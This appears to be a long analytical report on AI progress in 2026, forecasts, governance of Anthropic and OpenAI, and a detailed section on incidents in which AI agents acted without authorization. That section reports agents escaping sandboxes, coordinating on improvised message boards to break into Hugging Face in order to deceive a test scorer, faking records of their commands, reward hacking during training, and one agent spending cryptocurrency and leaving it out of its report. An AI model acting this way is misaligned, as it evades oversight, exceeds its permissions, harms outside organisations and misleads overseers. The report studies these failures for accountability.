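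Anthropic used its own models to decide which work Claude led, so the 26% is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) found that an earlier self-assessment, Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and badly framed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents succeed at ordinary research work inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

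Naam reads the same data much more pessimistically. OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible assignments. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tests are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He also finds that the length of tasks on which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters expected.

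Both readings of OpenAI's data can be right, because success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. A researcher who can check a result in five minutes may gain a lot from an agent that succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task, but someone who won't check the work needs a success rate far above 80%. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence against fully automated AI research in the near future, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up from AI assistance.

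iXBT notes that comparisons over time are also flawed because employees may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, OpenAI's figures understate the improvement. OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether safeguards are keeping up

There is much less data on safeguards. Chan and colleagues want companies to find out whether safety research is keeping pace. They propose tracking the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. For example, companies could report how they divide staff and computing power between kinds of research, and could count afterwards how many AI errors reviewers had missed.

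The clearest record is of models outgrowing the tests used to measure them. METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a larger set of tasks and used it to estimate new horizons for 14 models. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered that set "now nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of it. The longer tasks followed in November, so for much of 2026 METR lacked enough hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. These tasks test capability rather than safety, but developers need to know what a model can do before they can know which safeguards it needs.

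Staff time is another constraint. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited.

Outside evaluators get little time to test models, but the available figures don't show whether that time is shrinking. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and used five tasks. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. These figures can't establish a trend because the two evaluators tested different companies' models for different things. A useful series would show how many days of access one evaluator had for each of a developer's releases, and how many tests it wanted to run but couldn't.

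Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models in quick succession, one in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express. METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, so the last two probably finished training while METR was still there. At this pace, evaluators cannot investigate every model in that depth unless they stay at the company permanently or reuse most of their earlier work.

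OpenAI recorded 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. This is some evidence that safety work is growing as capability rises, but the figure measures effort rather than results, and it doesn't show whether safety's share of total research effort grew.

Together, the figures show that it is hard to measure AI capabilities as fast as they improve. They don't show whether safeguards are also falling behind. Determining that would require companies to publish their repair times.

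### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on tests. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative. If the horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would pass 70 hours by the end of the year. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

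Forecasts of AI's ability to do real work, by contrast, have been too high. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, the AI Futures Project expected AI to be completing tasks that take people months by about now, at least in its fast version. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. The same forecaster can therefore underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate its progress on real work. Some people who now predict an imminent takeoff rely on the tests.

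METR's November report alarmed many people who already feared a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom still expect the greatest dangers to be a few years away.

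In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that others are treating a possibility as the baseline. He also thinks much of the alarm is late, because people could have drawn the same conclusions from what the companies had been saying for months. These forecasters mostly know each other and read the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

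A much larger but older survey produced less alarming results. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and published the results in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2047.

The wording of the question explains part of the gap between 2027 and 2047. AI could automate most AI research long before it could do every task, and automating that research matters most for recursive self-improvement. The researchers also answered three years before METR's report. Planning safety work around the 2047 date is therefore risky, since the dangers could arrive well before AI can do every task.

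### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Better data would help only if people disagree about things that data can show. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the premises that divide optimists from pessimists. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.

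The models compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The researchers compared how often each kind of premise caused a root disagreement with how often it would do so if disagreements simply followed what people talked about:

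| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (how one thing leads to another) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest concerned definitions. Speakers mostly disagreed about what AI will do and how it will come about. They talked a lot about current facts but seldom disagreed about them, and hardly anyone disputed that human extinction would be bad.

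These arguments come from guests on one podcast, who may hold their views for reasons they didn't mention. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the reviewers didn't check how the models compared arguments. Many of the interviews took place before the events of 2026, and facts such as the speed-up at Anthropic have since become disputed.

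Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, argued that catastrophic risks are manageable because AI will develop gradually and people will find countermeasures along the way. Roman Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Koçak and colleagues traced most of this disagreement to differing forecasts of whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

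Confirmation that AI progress has doubled in speed would weaken LeCun's argument, which depends on gradual development. Slower progress would do little to reassure Yampolskiy. He compares controlling superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more, and he would doubt that anyone could do that, however long they had to prepare.

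## Incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization

LeCun expects people to find countermeasures as AI develops. The incidents of 2026 tested that expectation, because AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems that nobody had asked them to access. The best documented by far is the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report about the attack on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, came out the same day.

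### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a known security flaw to break into a program. To prove it had succeeded, each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and its instructions allowed it to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without internet access.

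Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that about 1,200 of them used this message board over the next five days. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

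The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments, and others agreed on rules for who could change shared files. When the attack accelerated on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined it.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and copied four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said publicly that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Later disclosures showed that the agents had also accessed four other services, Abdullahi (2026) reported on 30 July in *Rogue OpenAI Agent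 Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- 26 May: Agents use the software server to reach the internet. At about this time, an OpenAI team notices the forbidden access and an early message board.
- 27 June: A security alarm goes off. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym agents that are using a message board, but advise that the test need not stop.
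- 4–5 July: The agents' traffic crashes the server. Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of it, shut it down and start repairs.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose.
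- 19–20 July: Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym and to connect its own agents with the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI makes the connection public.

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise that its agents were involved, 55 days after agents first got onto the internet through the server. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion much sooner. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and other authorities before OpenAI came forward.

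The quick repair in July failed. Staff closed the routes that the agents had used, but the leaders of the incident response did not yet know how important the message board was. Agents found another route within about a day of the restart. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used access keys left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control, so by then stopping the original agents would not have been enough.

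OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for, so the calculation doesn't show how well the same monitors would catch a different kind of misconduct.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It says the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks.

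METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held these flags back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks with the flags they already had.

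If agents were only after answers, OpenAI might prevent these incidents by keeping answers out of reach and removing the impossible tasks. But agents trying to deceive an inspector have a reason to attack anything that might reveal information about the inspector, including systems that hold no answers.

Nobody has found evidence that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later evidence contradicts Fortune's further claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group learn to cheat. They also tended to help their "peers" in general, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for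 the others.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, METR found faked entries that showed an agent running one command when it had actually run another. All the fakes it found were small trials, and in their reasoning the agents were concerned with the automatic scorer rather than human overseers. Agents could use the same skill to deceive people, though METR saw none planning to do so.

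METR's findings are the best independent evidence on motive, but they have serious limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could redact the report, although METR says it flagged any redaction important to its conclusions.

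### Other cases in 2026

Hugging Face was not the only victim. In the table below, "by" gives the latest possible date.

| Case | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems | From April | In a later review of 141,000 test runs | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents entered four Australian government websites | By September | By September | September |
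| OpenAI's agents interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways | Summer | By 26 September | By 26 September |
| An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September |
| Several developers' agents read records at Indian organisations | By October | By 15 October, in the developers' own reviews | 15 October |
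| OpenAI's models entered live data portals, and one spent a stranger's test cryptocurrency | By October | By October | By 16 October |

The Australian sites included a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent got past the portal's controls and opened non-public files, but no patient records were found among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The Indian cases look worse in this respect, because agents read personal data and confidential business records, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, did not name the developers, but an unnamed senior official identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue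 Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

*OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes models that were only supposed to look up public data. The model that spent the cryptocurrency had run out of funds for a coding task, and it left the spending out of its report. The cryptocurrency was for testing, so the owner presumably lost little, but an overseer who relied on the report would have missed the spending.

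Neither the Indian organisations nor the three companies that Anthropic's models entered noticed the intrusions. People learned what had happened only because the developers checked their own records and chose to tell them. Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its cases more than three months after it happened.

OpenAI seems to have detected the escape on 20 September much faster. In a lawsuit against the company, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that it noticed the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, IBTimes UK reported. No court has tested this claim. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was a false alarm. If California is right and this alert was urgent, OpenAI's detection time had fallen from days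 to minutes, but its response still didn't meet its new standard. OpenAI then paused more of its work.

Agents from more than one company have failed in this way. METR cites an AISI incident report about other developers' agents, which had also improvised message boards.

A more recent case may have been a deliberate attack, in which the agent did what its operator wanted. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had blocked an agent that was looking for cloud-computing credentials, and that related attacks had obtained credentials at two other companies. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* argues for distinguishing deliberate attacks from cases in which agents exceed their task, citing a criminal campaign in September that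 used AI to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries. Aligning an agent better with its operator would not prevent an attack like that.

### The causes that investigators name

Faulty tests contributed to several incidents. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, and Anthropic's models broke into the three companies during misconfigured tests. According to CERT-In, the developers whose agents reached Indian organisations were running research and tests on the open internet.

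Weak monitoring let the Hugging Face attack continue. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the reasoning of coding agents that its employees used, and gave less attention to agents in research tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI also failed to act on warnings it received, so better monitoring alone would not have solved the problem.

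OpenAI's most troubling finding concerns training, because a model carries what it learns there into every later task. One training exercise asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the scoring program rewarded this as a success. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the model tried to get round the limits of its environment more often as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents remained about as common throughout, but serious cases rose sharply.

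Capability mattered more in some incidents than in others. At Hugging Face, agents found and exploited flaws that the software's developers did not know about. In India, they used passwords and keys that organisations had left exposed, and Anthropic's models also used basic methods to break in. A less capable model might have managed some of these simpler break-ins.

In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that giving models the same instructions and surrounding software as its customers' agents could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This is good news for customers, but it leaves open how the models would behave if an operator used weaker instructions.

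No outside body has yet established how much each cause contributed. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such misconduct and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR's inquiry at OpenAI covered neither question.

### Whether haste was to blame

OpenAI's report does not name haste as a cause of these failures, and METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. If rapid development did cause the failures, they would directly support the claim that rapid progress makes AI systems harder to control. The closest documented evidence of haste is OpenAI's decisions in June and July. Staff let a test continue after tracing a security alarm to it, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

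These facts show poor judgement, at least in hindsight, but they don't show why people decided as they did. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack, so a launch date for that model cannot explain the restart. A longer interruption would have helped only if staff had used it to investigate the message board.

According to Reuters reporting relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, employees had warned OpenAI's executives and board about weak security. Researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. In August, after the attack, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and regularly checks its internal tools.

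Blaming haste is an inference, because a company that underestimated the danger or cared too little about security might also behave like this. A message in which a manager rejected a longer shutdown because of a deadline would be much stronger evidence, and California's lawsuit could uncover such messages if they exist.

### Security errors or warnings of catastrophe

There is a good case for treating these incidents as ordinary security failures. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports CERT-In's finding that the agents in India exploited familiar weaknesses, such as keys left in public code. The official who spoke to The Indian Express called the damage relatively limited. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible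 tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Nothing in these accounts suggests damage near $1.4 billion, the level at which an incident counts as more than a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale.

If this view is right, the fixes don't require slower AI development. Developers would mainly need stronger sandboxes and faster responses, and everyone else would need to stop leaving passwords in public places.

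People who see the attack as a warning of catastrophe worry more about the agents' conduct than about the damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that in her personal view the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". OpenAI has also called it a warning shot. The fear, which Amodei shares, is that much more capable agents with the same disregard for limits could do enormous harm.

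The Hugging Face case gives this fear some support, because the damage stayed small for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's control. The agents were looking for information about a scorer, and had enough access to do more harm if they had pursued a different goal. Many of them, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, a week before OpenAI realised they were its own.

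But the catastrophic version depends on more capable models behaving the same way, and GPT-6 Astra's test results were mixed on that point. The evidence so far is not enough to determine whether developers will correct this behaviour before models become capable enough to cause a disaster.

The weaknesses were ordinary, but CERT-In observed that AI found and exploited them faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do. An exposed password at a small company may have caused no trouble for years because no criminal thought the company worth searching. Agents can search thousands of such companies, so an error that used to be harmless may become dangerous.

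### What incident counts cannot show

The number of known incidents rose steeply in the second half of 2026. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public by mid-November.

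These totals measure different things. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident even though 700 agents took part, and one incident can affect several organisations. A failed attempt may count the same as a successful one, and IBTimes UK cautions that California's figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

Companies also began to search much harder. After July, OpenAI used improved detection methods to go back through millions of training and test records. In September it described an "extensive and ongoing review" of its agents' internet use, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Better detection can raise the number of reported incidents even when the real number falls. If a company's agents break into 100 systems in spring and 50 in autumn, and it detects 10% of the spring cases and 60% of the autumn ones, its count rises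 from 10 to 30. Conversely, a company that stops looking will report fewer incidents however its agents behave.

Incident counts are also unreliable for comparing companies. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every large developer faces such risks and that California had singled out one of them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer that discloses everything will look worse than one that keeps quiet. METR's investigators shared this concern. They admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting choices, though they stood by the report's conclusions. Laws that require companies to report incidents could make the counts more complete.

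A rate based on comparable runs would be more informative than a count. An outside body could take random samples of runs from successive models, search them all with the same method, and report the number of unauthorised actions per million runs. OpenAI's review of its training run comes closest to this, but OpenAI worked alone and followed only one model through training. Even a well-designed rate would depend on accurate records, and agents at OpenAI had already learned to falsify records on a small scale.

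## What ownership and funding reward

Whether or not haste contributed to the Hugging Face attack, someone at every frontier developer has to decide when safety is worth losing money for. The most detailed public account of who decides, and at what price, is the prospectus (S-1) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before it first sold shares to the public. Nearly a third of its 335 pages lists risks. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies such sales, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose many risks. Warnings also help protect a company from investors who sue after a loss, so they show what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible rather than what its managers expect.

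### What Anthropic told investors

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic would lose less than that by releasing nothing for six months, because many customers who moved to a new model would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. But old models also lose value quickly. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after OpenAI had made a fivefold price cut in July. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

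The filing also describes the danger of using models to build models. Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work". A flawed model might, for example, weaken the tests meant to catch flaws in its successor. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

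Anthropic also tells investors that, with AI now contributing to research, progress could become so fast that it goes "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This puts the claim that rapid progress makes systems harder to control into a legal document. It adds no measurement, so it is poor evidence that the claim is true, but Anthropic's directors will find it hard to say later that they hadn't foreseen the problem.

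The prospectus is less bold than Amodei's essays about slowing down unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors have bought shares in a company that plans to succeed through something it also lists among its main dangers.

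Amodei sounded firmer on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message that Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to take as long as he needed to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay, which went further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus would suggest.

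### Revenue, cash and computing contracts

Anthropic has grown extremely fast and roughly breaks even on its operations. The 2025 figures below come from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, the second-quarter 2026 figures from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and the third-quarter figures from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

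| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (full year) | $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes and similar instruments that can turn into shares, and what it owed the holders grew as it became more valuable.

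At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its public share sale raised about $79 billion more, and a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC raised another $26 billion. It has to pay $69.8 billion within 12 months under its existing contracts. A six-week delay therefore would not threaten its survival.

The longer-term contracts are much larger, and press reports give different totals because they count different things:

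- Yeni Şafak's figure of at least $417 billion covers chips and servers that Anthropic has firmly agreed to rent since late 2025.
- 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* relays a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic cannot cancel about 80% of this, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Since 80% of $518 billion is about $414 billion, the first figure probably describes roughly this firm part.
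- The amended prospectus of 2 November gives $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure.

The last total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic can pay that amount only if it keeps growing or raising money, and it warns that it may need more financing "sooner than expected". New investors can refuse to provide that financing, even though they can't outvote the founders.

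### The duties of a public benefit corporation

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its founding document. For Anthropic, that purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

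The directors may therefore give up profit for safety. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it might delay or abandon business opportunities. But the law doesn't set how much weight each of the three interests must get, so a board that gives a safety problem a little weight and releases the model anyway has also balanced them. Delaware's statute protects that decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

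Under the same statute, only shareholders can sue the directors to enforce this balancing duty, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. A hospital that loses its records to a runaway agent could sue for its own losses under other laws, but it couldn't sue the directors for breaching this duty.

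The directors of an ordinary company also have considerable freedom. They can postpone a risky product by arguing that a scandal would cost shareholders more in the end. Public-benefit status matters most when that argument fails because the harm would fall almost entirely on outsiders. Courts have little experience with such cases. The consequences for companies worth trillions are largely unknown, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

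### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic separates the right to profits from the right to decide by issuing five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% together | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | No |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
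| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders keep their 50.1% however many shares they sell or give away. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and if they don't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei therefore can't use it alone, and a serious quarrel among the founders would give influence to ordinary investors.

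Management and the board, not shareholders, make decisions such as postponing a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust matters more for these decisions because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and its share lets them elect four of the seven directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but directors can, so trustees who thought Amodei reckless would have to act through the directors they elect.

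The trust elects three directors on its own, Head Topics reports. It also nominates a fourth, but the company can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If Head Topics describes the rule correctly, the trust can count on only three of the board's seven votes without the founders' agreement.

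Empty seats have weakened the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. Under the rules at that time, Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had disagreed, he would normally have won.

The trust can also lose its power altogether. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end it. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it, presumably through one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote. If the trust appointed directors who blocked a model the founders wanted to release, the founders could not replace those directors directly, but they could overrule the trust with enough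 employees behind them. Ordinary investors alone could not do this if the vote required a majority that included the Class F share, so the founders protect the trust from other investors but can still threaten it themselves.

Accounts of the trust's everyday powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Libnanews, working from the final prospectus, says the trust appoints and advises but doesn't set strategy. Both accounts may be true if the trust stops decisions through its directors. The trust also receives advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

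The trust's influence should grow as the founders leave. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the Class F share lapses and Class A holders elect the remaining directors. Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees have the right background for that larger role. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the chief executive of a global health charity, and he thinks they look better equipped for good governance than for AI safety.

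### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI comes closer to putting safety first in its formal rules. In an October 2025 restructuring, its business became a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation then held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, so the foundation's control rests on special voting rights rather than the size of its stake.

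The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

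Anthropic's directors are allowed to put safety before profit, while OpenAI's are supposed to ignore profit on safety questions. But OpenAI's conditions set no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before the committee halts it. The OpenAI foundation and the company also began with nearly the same people on their boards, which makes it harder for one to discipline the other. The conditions may not last, either. A critic quoted by Fortune wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was getting in the way of selling shares at a good price. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

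Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations with no outside trust or foundation over them. Shares with ten votes each give Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about half of its votes, and give Mark Zuckerberg a majority at Meta. Zuckerberg could overrule investors who wanted a model released, but also investors who wanted more caution. Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

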